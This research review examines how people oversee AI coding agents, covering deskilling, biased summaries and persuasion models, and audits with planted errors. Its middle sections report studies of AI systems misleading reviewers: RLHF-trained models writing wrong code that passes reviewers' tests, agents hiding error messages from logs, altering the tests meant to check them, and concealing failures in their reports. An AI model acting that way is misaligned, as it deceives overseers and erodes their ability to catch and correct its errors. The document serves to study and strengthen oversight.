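A mental model is a person's working understanding of what a machine will do and where it tends to fail. Pilots who lost track of the autopilot's mode had an inaccurate mental model of a machine whose rules stayed the same. A coding agent's rules may change, because a new release of its language model can alter how it interprets instructions and what mistakes it makes without changing how the screen looks.

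An upgrade can also make the agent better overall but worse in one respect. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Yin and others in which efforts to improve models' reasoning increased tool hallucination, where a model invents a tool, calls a real one incorrectly or misreports what it returned. A supervisor who had learned to trust the old model's account of its tools would have no obvious reason to trust the new model's account less.

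Reviewers may also see too few errors to learn from. Suppose someone reviews 20 pieces of work a day, one in 100 contains a silent error, and a new model arrives every 40 working days. Between releases, the reviewer would see 800 pieces of work, eight of them with errors. At the 39% catch rate in the programming study, the reviewer would notice about three. Three examples are not much to learn a pattern from, and the next release may make them irrelevant. A new model that makes fewer errors benefits the organisation but gives the reviewer even less to learn from.

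The classic finding that supervisors need an accurate mental model very probably holds for agents. It is less certain that they will acquire one through experience. In the programming study, people who often delegated work to agents were no better at resolving silent defects, which is consistent with this doubt. But that comparison did not involve a change of AI model, so it does not show how much detection declines after an upgrade or how long people take to adjust.

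### Do people lose the skill to check?

Bainbridge expected people's skills to fade once a machine did the work. The most direct evidence of this from modern AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark possible polyps on the screen. From then on, the date of each examination determined whether the software was on or off.

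The researchers compared only examinations done without the software: 795 in the three months before its introduction and 648 in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average. The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. It fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

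This was an observational before-and-after comparison, with no group of doctors who worked without the software throughout. The number of examinations also rose, from 795 to 1,382, after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022 and freed the centres to take more patients from waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload could explain the fall. He also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

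Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera. Inspection time could strongly affect detection, and without it, we can't use these figures to distinguish a hurried doctor from a less skilled one.

One of the study's secondary results strengthens that doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with the software on, compared with 22.4% with it off and 28.4% without any help a few months earlier. The difference between 25.3% and 28.4% was not significant. Still, if the doctors had lost only unaided skill, they should have done at least as well with the software as they had before. Heavier schedules, a different mix of patients, or less careful examinations in general could have lowered the rates both with and without the software.

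Budzyń and colleagues conclude from the same numbers that trials comparing assisted with unassisted work may overstate the benefit of AI if using it has already made the doctors worse at working unassisted. Any organisation that tests an AI tool on its regular users faces this problem, and can avoid it by measuring their unaided performance before they start using the tool.

A later trial by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without the software, then with it, and then without it again, and measured how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

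| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse after the software was gone, but the small fall among experienced doctors is too uncertain to rule out a real loss. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.76 to 1.12, and 0.76 would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

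Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may have measured different things. The Polish doctors worked without the software on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Relying on the software could change how people search visually, and the effect could disappear after they stop using it. That would be reassuring for doctors who give up the software, but less so for the many professionals who will use AI on most days and occasionally have to work without it.

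*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Skill loss is therefore possible, but the cause of that one positive result is uncertain. The effect could be larger for people who supervise agents, because a doctor using polyp-detection software still performs the whole examination, while a programmer using an agent may stop writing code. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* described getting "rusty" for this reason, but the study did not measure anyone's skill over time.

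### Does overseeing agents degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues combine many of these concerns into one argument, which they summarise as "oversight degrades the overseer". It has four steps.

1. Agents produce more than people can follow and repeatedly ask for approval, which turns an active worker into a passive monitor.
2. With extended use, people practise the underlying work less, and their skill, vigilance and critical judgement decline.
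3. They then approve more quickly and catch fewer errors.
4. Developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate agents, so the agents come to produce confident, easily skimmed output that discourages scrutiny. Oversight then gets worse still.

There is direct evidence that people monitor agents passively. Anthropic's users approved nearly every request, and many turned the requests off. Mitchell and colleagues also cite interviews in which experienced developers said they trusted an agent's plan to match what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

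The evidence that abilities decline is less direct. Some of it comes from other uses of AI. In one experiment, people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions, but the experiment measured brain activity during writing, not the ability to find errors. Bainbridge's argument about fading skills supports the claim, and so does the Polish colonoscopy study if the software caused the decline. The Norwegian trial counts somewhat against it.

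To show that this decline makes people worse at overseeing agents, researchers would have to follow the same reviewers over months. The silent-defect study shows that many people oversee agents badly, but it doesn't show that overseeing made them worse, and they improved over a session. Reviewers in Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments also became more accurate in later waves, though the better ones may have been more likely to return. Checking an AI's work can evidently teach people something, at least when they have to judge it themselves or find out what they missed. The risk of getting worse is greater for someone who approves requests for months without learning which were mistakes.

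Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes several actions in sequence as the person tries to keep up. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to adapt. Both replies are reasonable, but the second depends on a forecast about how fast people learn, and the programmers learned quite fast, going from 28% to 51% within one session.

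The claim that poor oversight leads to worse agents is the most speculative step, and Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential". Its parts have some support, since developers train models on human feedback and users prefer models that flatter them. But this does not show that tired reviewers' approvals have made any agent's errors harder to catch. The loop also depends on those approvals being used in training. Mitchell and colleagues note a shift towards training on feedback from AI systems, which they see as weakening human feedback as a corrective, but the same shift would weaken the loop. Researchers could test the idea by training one agent on approvals from rested reviewers and another on approvals from exhausted ones, then asking a fresh group to find the errors in both agents' work.

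## What changes when an AI system chooses what its own reviewer sees?

A cockpit instrument normally measures the aircraft independently of the autopilot. If the autopilot lets the aircraft sink, the altimeter still shows the descent, and a pilot who looks at it can catch the mistake. This independence is never perfect, because an autopilot and a display can share a faulty sensor, but the classic experiments relied on it. Skitka's students could check their aid against the gauges, and Rovira's participants a recommendation against the map.

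People who supervise AI agents often rely on the agent's own account of its work, such as a summary, a plan or an explanation. The billing function in the silent-defect study ignored refunds, but an agent could truthfully report that the function kept a running total and passed every check. If the agent had misunderstood the requirement, the same misunderstanding would affect both the code and the report. A programmer would learn nothing more about refunds by rereading this report, whereas a pilot does learn more about the aircraft by studying the altimeter for longer. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if that person "can independently see into the loop".

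### Where the account comes from

How much an account can mislead a reviewer depends on what produced it. An independent filter, which selects from work it did not produce, is the least worrying source. The mammography software in the Swedish trial, for example, scored scans it had not produced. It could overlook a tumour, but a radiologist who doubted a low score could read the scan.

A filter can also share the agent's blind spots, for example if the same language model writes the code and then checks it. Suppose one piece of work in ten is flawed, and each of two checkers passes all the sound work and 20% of the flawed work. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of the flawed work will get past both, and about one in 226 of the pieces they both approve will be flawed. If they overlook the same flaws, the reviewer still sees two approvals, but about one in 46 of the approved pieces will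 be flawed, the same as with a single checker.

Training can also shape an account to win approval. This can lower both terms in the earlier formula for the share of all errors a person catches, *r* × *h*. The account may show a smaller share of the errors (*r*). The person may also catch a smaller share of those it shows (*h*), because training discourages only the errors that reviewers notice. Fewer noticeable errors would be an improvement if nothing else changed, but a reviewer who sees fewer errors can't tell whether the work got better or the remaining errors got harder to see.

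### How a rational reviewer approves flawed work

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows why knowing that an account is biased may not be enough for a careful reviewer to correct for the bias. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants convictions, and a judge convicts anyone who is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor has to report the result of the investigation honestly but can choose what kind of investigation to run. If the prosecutor chooses the one that produces the most convictions, the judge convicts 60% of defendants, despite knowing that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

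The same arithmetic applies to a reviewer of AI work. Suppose that 30 of 100 pieces are sound and 70 are flawed, and the reviewer approves a piece if it is at least 50% likely to be sound. Without any report, the reviewer would reject everything. If the system reports "good" for all 30 sound pieces and 30 of the flawed ones, a piece with a "good" report is 50% likely to be sound, so the reviewer approves all 60, including the 30 flawed ones.

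The reviewer reasons correctly here but gains nothing from the reports. Approving the 60 and rejecting the other 40 gives the right decision on 70 pieces, the same number as rejecting everything. The system gets twice as many approvals as it would have with fully honest reports. Someone who audited only the rejected work would also conclude that the system reported its failures honestly, because every piece it reported as bad really is flawed.

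A stricter reviewer does better. Let *p* be the share of work that is sound and *t* the probability of soundness the reviewer requires, with *t* higher than *p*. The system does best by adding flawed pieces to the "good" pile until sound ones make up only a share *t* of it. Since all the sound work is in that pile, the reviewer approves

*p* / *t*

of all the work. The table shows what this means for 100 pieces.

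| Sound pieces | Probability the reviewer requires | Pieces approved | Flawed pieces approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 60 | 30 |
| 30 | 90% | 33.3 | 3.3 |
| 90 | 95% | 94.7 | 4.7 |

When most of the work is bad, raising the reviewer's standard from 50% to 90% removes nearly all the flawed approvals. In the last row, which is closer to a good modern agent, a reviewer who demands 95% still approves almost half of the ten flawed pieces. If that reviewer accepted 90%, they would approve everything by default, and the system would not need to persuade them.

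The model assumes that the reviewer knows the reporting rule, which makes the reviewer harder to mislead than most people would be. Few people who read an agent's summary know how often it leaves out a problem, and someone who took "good" at face value would approve all 100 pieces if the system labeled them all good. The model also assumes that the system has found the perfect rule, which can overstate its ability to mislead the reviewer, because training is less exact and may stop well short of that rule.

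In the model, the reviewer is protected partly because the system cannot change a result once it has one. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* relaxes this assumption, using the example of a central bank that usually issues an official report but sometimes releases whatever message the country's leader prefers. The public cannot tell which it is reading. Suppose, similarly, that a perfectly honest checker writes most of the reports the reviewer sees, but the agent sometimes replaces them with its own "good". If 30% of the work is sound, a "good" report is worth acting on only if the agent replaces fewer than three sevenths of the reports. Beyond that point, a rational reviewer stops acting on any "good" report, including those from the honest checker.

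### When silence gives a problem away

An older result in economics suggests that hiding bad news should backfire. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot lie about them. A buyer who can tell that something is missing assumes the worst about it. A salesman with excellent results therefore shows them, and one with merely good results must then do the same so that the buyer doesn't assume they are worse. The same reasoning applies to each weaker result in turn, until hiding results has no benefit and the salesman discloses everything.

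For AI oversight, this would mean that reviewers could let the agent choose which evidence to show them, as long as they could verify it. They would treat a missing test result as a failed test, so the agent would do best by showing every result.

The argument depends on the reviewer knowing what the agent could have shown. Milgrom acknowledges that the buyer in the model can in effect verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". A reviewer who doesn't know which tests the agent ran can't do that. Suppose 90 of 100 pieces of work are sound, and the agent runs a decisive test on a random half of the sound pieces and a random half of the flawed ones, then shows only the passes. The reviewer sees 45 passes and 55 pieces with no result. Of those 55, 45 are sound but untested, five are flawed and untested, and five failed the test. A piece with no result is therefore still 82%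 likely to be sound. A reviewer who requires a 50% chance that a piece is sound will approve all 55, including the five that failed. If the reviewer knew that the agent had tested everything, a missing result would prove that the piece was flawed.

Limited time causes a similar problem. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts, and found that the salesman would show the most favourable ones. A buyer who knows the total number of facts can allow for this. Suppose an agent tests a flawed program that passes each test half the time, and reports three passes. The report can look the same whether the agent ran three tests or ten. Three passes in three tests would happen by luck only one time in eight, but at least three passes in ten would happen about 95% of the time.

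People also tend to be less suspicious than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found that senders in a laboratory game disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as expected. But many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders left out unless they got repeated feedback. Reviewers of AI work seldom get such feedback, because nobody tells them about the errors they approved.

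### Training on approval

The persuasion model describes only what a system could gain by misleading a reviewer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training makes a model more likely to mislead reviewers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's judgements of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those judgements, and then adjust the first model so that its outputs get higher predicted scores.

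Wen and colleagues trained small language models on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a long text and argued for its answer, and a reviewer had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and a reviewer had ten minutes to judge it and could run tests. Reviewers earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from before or after the training. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs, counting only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

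| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong outputs accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted verdicts of judges with no time limit | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at either task, but reviewers' approval of their outputs rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. Reviewers were still careful. They used the full three minutes on the questions in both conditions, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them.

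The trained models' mistakes were harder to find. On the questions, the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. Wrong programs often passed every test the reviewer wrote. They also had fewer functions and more tangled logic, so reviewers could not easily follow the code and relied on their tests. One wrong program passed all the reviewer's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but was easier to catch.

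In the programming experiment, the researchers lacked enough human ratings to train on. They had noticed that reviewers relied on a couple of simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest ones. The result is therefore not strictly about human approval, but this makes it more relevant today, because developers cannot avoid the problem just by replacing human ratings with an equally shallow automatic check. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often and also became more accurate, so the damage came from rewarding a poor measure of correctness rather than from training itself.

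The models had only about seven billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and the reviewers worked under time pressure. Only ten people reviewed programs, and the increase in their errors was barely significant (p = 0.049). The percentages are therefore weak evidence about agents in 2026. More recent evidence is consistent with these results but doesn't isolate the cause. Mitchell and colleagues list research on agents whose stated reasoning does not match what drove their actions, and on agents whose reports conceal failures. The silent-defect study can't show that training produces misleading code, because the researchers planted the defects.

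### Judging work from a partial view

Wen's reviewers could see the whole output but lacked the time or skill to judge it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when the people giving feedback see only part of what the system did. In its example, an agent installs software, and a person rates the agent's work from a log. The agent can discard error messages by adding a short instruction to its command. If the installation then fails, the log shows nothing, and the person has to guess whether the agent hid a failure or never tried.

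Suppose the person would give a visible failure −5 points, a hidden failure −6 and a skipped installation 0. If the person thinks an empty log hides a failure with probability *q*, the empty log scores −6 × *q* on average, which is better than −5 whenever *q* is below five sixths. Even someone who is 80% sure that the agent is hiding a failure will therefore give the empty log a higher score (−4.8) than a visible failure, which rewards the agent for hiding it.

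The general result is a theorem with a short explanation. Let *G* be the true value of what the system did and *G*′ the value it appears to have to the person. The two can differ in either direction:

*G*′ = *G* + overestimate − underestimate.

Training on the person's feedback favours the behaviour with the highest average *G*′. If that behaviour differs in a way that matters from the one that is truly best, it looks better but is worse. The person must therefore overestimate it more on average than the best behaviour, underestimate it less on average, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first "deceptive inflation". They call the second "overjustification", in which the system spends too much effort on making its good work visible, for example by filling the log with details that the person would rather not read. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same view.

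The theorem does not establish how large the loss will be, and the accompanying experiments use simulated people and toy installations. It also would not apply if the person knew exactly how the system behaved and reasoned perfectly, because appearance and reality would then agree on average, but Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic. Giving the training algorithm information about what the person could and could not see led to the best behaviour in three of four simulated cases, though the researchers attributed one of those three to luck.

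For interface designers, the result means that a rule for selecting what reviewers see can affect later training as well as the current review. If a developer trains an agent on approvals people gave through a filtered display, the agent may learn what the display leaves out.

### Findings that nobody asked for

A summary can leave out something important without any training on approval. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 short radiology scenarios, each describing a lump in the lung and a second, life-threatening finding such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Four language models almost always mentioned the second finding when asked to report all significant findings. When asked for a detailed work-up of the lump, GPT-4o mentioned the second finding in 8% of scenarios, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.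 None mentioned it when told to report only the lump.

The models did what the request said, and Shin does not suggest that they were hiding anything. The four models completed the work-up in 91% of cases overall. A developer who tested them only on describing lumps would have rated them highly. People do something similar. Shin cites an experiment in which 83% of radiologists looking for lung nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had added to the scan.

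Shin's follow-up with 24 of the scenarios is especially relevant to interfaces that summarise. When the request contained one narrow question about the lump, answers averaged 189 characters, compared with 1,770 for the open request, and almost none mentioned the dangerous finding. With three questions, answers were longer and Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned the finding 88% of the time, though the OpenAI models still never did. Designers usually keep summaries short and focused to save the reviewer's attention, but on this evidence, doing so can remove the warnings a reviewer most needs.

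Newer or larger models were not reliably better. GPT-5 never mentioned the dangerous finding under either narrow instruction, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely did. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned it in 83% to 96% of scenarios, even when the instructions expressly forbade it. Language models can therefore avoid this omission, but a reviewer who learned from one model to expect summaries to include dangers they didn't ask about could be badly wrong about the next model.

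In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 received GPT-4o mini's narrow reports together with the original descriptions and looked for anything critical that was missing. GPT-4o mini had left out the dangerous finding in all 24 scenarios, and Sonnet restored it every time. Sonnet also raised a false alert in three of 24 cases that contained no dangerous finding. It came from another company, saw the original material and had a broader instruction, so the test can't show which of these differences helped. The broader instruction may have been enough, since even GPT-4o mini found nearly everything when Shin asked it an open question.

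The task was easier than real work because each scenario contained a plainly worded danger. Two of the tested models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether the answers mentioned it. An agent summarising a week of code changes would first have to recognise that something was dangerous. An open request can recover only what a model noticed and left out.

### Relying on the plan

Experienced developers know that agents make mistakes, but many still use the agent's own account to check its work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at one large technology company. Most rarely watched an agent as it worked. When they reviewed its output, several treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done. One looked at the plan, raised any objections and then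 relied on the result, saying, "I don't care what it does in between."

Approving a plan is a sensible way to catch a bad idea early. The developers worked hard at it, questioning the agent's choices, breaking tasks into small pieces and sometimes writing the crucial lines themselves. But using the plan as evidence about the finished work is a problem, because the agent wrote it before starting the work, so it can't show any mistakes the agent made later.

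Several of the developers had seen agents stray from the plan. One described an agent that made an important technical decision in one part of a project and, hours later, made a different one elsewhere. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), another study of how developers supervise coding agents, quotes a developer who found agents "great at executing, but pretty bad at preserving product direction over time". Developers in that study responded by keeping the plan in front of the agent throughout the work. With this approach, agents may depart from the plan less often, but it does not show the reviewer when they do.

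Other checks in the interviews had the same weakness. One developer compared an agent's changes with the reasons it gave for them and was satisfied when they matched, even though both could be wrong. Another asked the agent to diagram how data moved through its code, which makes a large change easier to understand but still relies on the system under review. The second developer also gave two different agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed, which is better evidence as long as the agents don't tend to make the same mistakes.

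Developers relied on the agent most when they knew the least about the technology. One admitted to trusting the model about unfamiliar software libraries, and another had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month before. Reviewers are least able to spot an omission in these situations. However, one developer read and approved every line of serious work because colleagues would rely on them to explain exactly how it behaved.

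The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues show that skilled developers rely on agents' plans, but the study did not measure how often the agents departed from those plans or how many errors the developers missed. The developers' tasks were also fairly small, which made review easier and real-time monitoring less necessary than it would be for an agent working overnight.

### People cannot read everything

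Dhanorkar and colleagues defend these habits as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, and the volume of code to review supports their view. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer who went from changing a few hundred lines of code a week to changing between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting coding agents. At 400 lines an hour, reading 15,000 lines would take 37.5 hours, a full working week.

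Developers also don't want an agent to consult them about everything. *Hedwig* (2026), which describes a system that varies how independently a coding agent works, includes a survey of 21 experienced users. Thirteen listed subtle bugs that pass review among their main concerns. Yet 11 of the 21 preferred the agent to check in only at important milestones, and another two only when something risky or unexpected happened.

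A biased summary can also be better than a small sample of the raw record. Suppose a developer has time to read a fifth of the code and catches 70% of the errors in it, or 14% of all errors. If a summary mentions half of the errors and the developer recognises 60% of those, the developer catches 30%. Reading the sample would be the better use of time only if the summary mentioned fewer than about a quarter of the errors. Many summaries surely mention more than that, especially for routine work in which the agent knows what went wrong and has no incentive to leave it out.

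This is a good argument for using summaries, but it considers only the number of errors, not their kind. The errors in a randomly chosen fifth of the code should resemble those in the rest, whereas a summary may leave out the same kind of error every time. A developer who uses only summaries could get steadily better at catching the kinds of errors the summaries mention without ever seeing the kinds they omit.

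The raw record is not completely independent of the agent either. A list of changed lines shows what the agent changed, regardless of its summary, but the agent wrote those lines, and Wen's models learned to write code that was harder to review. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* warns that agents may also alter the tests meant to check their work, in which case a passing result is partly the agent's own account.

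### More vigilance and better-calibrated trust

Supervisors are usually told to pay more attention, which works when the evidence of an error is on the screen, as in Skitka's gauges. It does little when the evidence is missing or when training has made the error look right. The reviewer in the persuasion example is perfectly attentive and still approves 30 flawed pieces. Wen's reviewers worked at least as hard on the trained model's programs and accepted more of the wrong ones. Their pay already depended on being right, so a bonus for accuracy might not have changed the result. Extra attention helps only if the reviewer can examine something other than the agent's account, such as the code or a test the agent did not choose.

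Calibrating trust to a system's average reliability fails for a different reason. Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks, 95 of them sound. Its summaries describe those 95 accurately but omit the flaws in the other five, so 95% of the summaries are accurate. A reviewer who gives each summary a 95% chance of being accurate is perfectly calibrated but, working from the summaries alone, catches none of the five flawed tasks.

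The problem is not entirely new, because an alarm that was 95% reliable could be just as useless if all its failures were misses. But experimenters usually decided in advance which faults an alarm would miss, and operators could find those faults on the gauges. With an agent's summary, whatever caused the flaw may also cause the omission, so accuracy on sound work is almost no guide to accuracy on flawed work. A reviewer needs to know how often the summary mentions a flaw when there is one, and nobody can calculate that from the summaries alone, however many of them turn out to be true.

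## How can an interface adapt without hiding errors from the reviewer?

An organisation can find out how often an interface hides flaws by planting some and counting how many the reviewer catches. Airports use this method, called threat image projection, in X-ray screening. Software inserts a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the screen shows at once whether the software had planted it. If it had, the screener checks the bag again without the fake item; otherwise, staff search the bag.

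Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million planted threats that 728 screeners at one European airport saw over four years. The software planted a threat in 2.9% of bags. The researchers compared screeners' scores with their results in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted threats had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught only 79% of the covert items, a smaller share than they caught of the planted threats. The scores are therefore better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real threats they would find.

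### Do planted errors make people better at finding real ones?

The airport data cannot show whether planting threats helps, because every screener worked with planted threats. Laboratory research gives a reason to expect some benefit, since people miss more targets when targets are rare, and planting targets makes them less rare. A meta-analysis, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, found that people miss rare targets mainly because they become less willing to report one, not less able to recognise it.

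Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in one display out of ten. Students found more of these Ts, with almost no false alarms, when the researchers added displays they knew contained a T and gave feedback on those. In a later experiment with two possible targets, T and O, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

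The benefit depended on which targets the researchers planted. When they planted only one letter, students got no better at finding the other. This is a serious limit for AI oversight, because a reviewer who keeps seeing planted security holes may get better at finding such holes but no better at noticing that a billing function ignores refunds.

Planting also has drawbacks. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, simulated a clinic that drops its second reader and plants tumours among the remaining reader's images, keeping the workload the same. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. People found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and in one of the two experiments they took 22.8 seconds to decide that an image was clear, up from 13.5. Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that people could tell targets from harmless shapes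 better than under double reading, and advised against a clinical trial. At the airport's rate of 2.9%, both the drawbacks and the benefits would probably be smaller.

### Learning to spot the fakes

Screeners might learn to recognise planted images instead of threats. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested this with 83 professional screeners and 600 images from an airport's working system. In about one image in six, the planted item lay at an odd angle to everything around it, which raised the detection rate by about 6.5 percentage points. This flaw distorted the airport's scores only slightly, since without it screeners would have missed 12.8% of planted threats instead of 11.7%. Planting threats in nearly empty trays and other simple images distorted the scores more, and leaving those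 images out lowered the detection rate by about 10 percentage points.

Screeners' scores at the airport in Buser and colleagues' study rose over the four years, but the researchers could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had started to remember the images. They also warn that a screener who learns that a suspicious item was not planted may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe.

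A bug planted in an AI agent's work can end up in a product if the reviewer misses it, whereas the fake bombs used in airport screening exist only on the screen. An organisation should therefore plant errors in a copy of the work, or remove them automatically after the review.

The organisation also has to choose where to plant the errors. Planting them directly on the reviewer's screen measures only *h*, the share of displayed errors that the reviewer catches. Planting them before the filter runs also measures *r*, the share that the filter lets through. If the organisation plants 200 errors before the filter, 120 reach the screen and the reviewer catches 60, then *r* is 0.6, *h* is 0.5, and the reviewer catches 30% of the planted errors.

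Measuring how well each reviewer catches errors takes a long time. Buser and colleagues found that a moderately reliable score required about 100 planted threats per screener, and nearly twice as many once most screeners scored highly. Someone who reviews 20 pieces of AI work a day, 3% of them with planted errors, would need about 170 working days to reach 100. The agent's underlying model might change several times before then. A team of ten could reach 100 together in about three and a half weeks, and their combined score would be enough to judge the interface, though not each person.

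### Random audits of what the filter hides

Planted errors test only for problems that somebody thought to plant. To find others, an auditor can check a random sample of the items that the filter hid. In DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, about 7.65% of the sentences that no reviewer saw were wrong. An auditor who never makes a mistake and checks *n* of these sentences will find at least one error with probability

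1 − (1 − 0.0765)^*n*.

An auditor who checks 40 sentences and recognises every error has about a 96% chance of finding at least one. An auditor who recognises only 70% of errors finds one in about 5.4% of sentences (0.7 × 0.0765), so the chance falls to about 89%. Checking 40 more sentences would have added only 14% to the 280 that reviewers were already reading.

An audit this small shows that the filter hides errors but gives only a rough estimate of how many. A perfect auditor would typically find three errors in the 40 sentences, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 20% for the hidden error rate.

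Audits that find no errors also help the organisation set an upper limit on the error rate. If the true error rate is *p*, the probability of *n* clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 / *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 audits that find no errors, the organisation can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, provided the auditor misses nothing. If the auditor catches only 70% of errors, the limit rises to about 1.4%.

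Even a 1% limit on the error rate may be too high, because an agent that takes 100,000 unreviewed actions could make 1,000 mistakes. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 audits with no errors found. Organisations can get more from the same effort by sampling the most dangerous kinds of action more heavily. They also have to start again when the model changes. If that happens every 40 working days, 300 audits come to seven or eight a day, more than a third of the workload of someone who reviews 20 items a day.

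An audit is useful only if the sample is random and the auditor reads the raw record rather than the agent's summaries. The errors auditors find are good candidates for planting later, because the agent made them itself and the filter hid them.

### Showing the state of the world instead of the agent's report

Pilots can use an altimeter reading to check whether the autopilot is doing what it should. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TaskVM, which provides a similar check for agents that operate ordinary software by clicking and typing. In the paper's example, a user wants to postpone a project briefing by a day. The calendar entry and the team announcement have to change, but a flight booking must stay as it is.

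For each part of the task, TaskVM shows side by side the value the user wants, any value that must not change, and the value now visible in the application. The agent cannot mark its own work as finished. A separate verifier first checks a new screenshot to confirm that the wanted changes are there and the protected values are intact. The screen also shows which actions the user can reverse, which they can only compensate for (such as by sending a correction after a mistaken message), and which are permanent.

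In an automated test, TaskVM met every requirement in 21 of 36 tasks, compared with 18 for an agent that used the same language model without this structure. That difference could easily be due to chance, and TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long.

Yang and colleagues then had 37 people supervise an agent through both TaskVM and a chat window beside a video of the agent's screen. The agent's actions were prerecorded, so people saw the same behaviour and errors with either interface.

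| Measure | Chat | TaskVM | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.36 | 5.54 | Yes |
| Sense of control over recovery (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 5.56 | Yes |
| Correct answers about the state of the task | 73.3% | 84.8% | No |
| Successful interventions by the end of the trial | 51.4% | 51.4% | No |
| Median time to intervene | 65.7 s | 85.3 s | No |

People trusted the agent more and felt more in control, but there is no firm evidence that they understood more or intervened better. This is worrying if reviewers are supposed to stay sceptical. The comparison of understanding was weak because only eight people answered the questions under both conditions.

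The identical success rates are also hard to interpret. By the end of the trial, 36 of the 37 participants had succeeded with exactly one of the two interfaces, and nobody had succeeded with both. If success with one were independent of success with the other, about nine people should have succeeded with both. Yang and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in how individuals intervened, but that would not explain why nobody succeeded twice. Something in the tasks or the scoring may have determined the results, in which case they are weak evidence about either interface.

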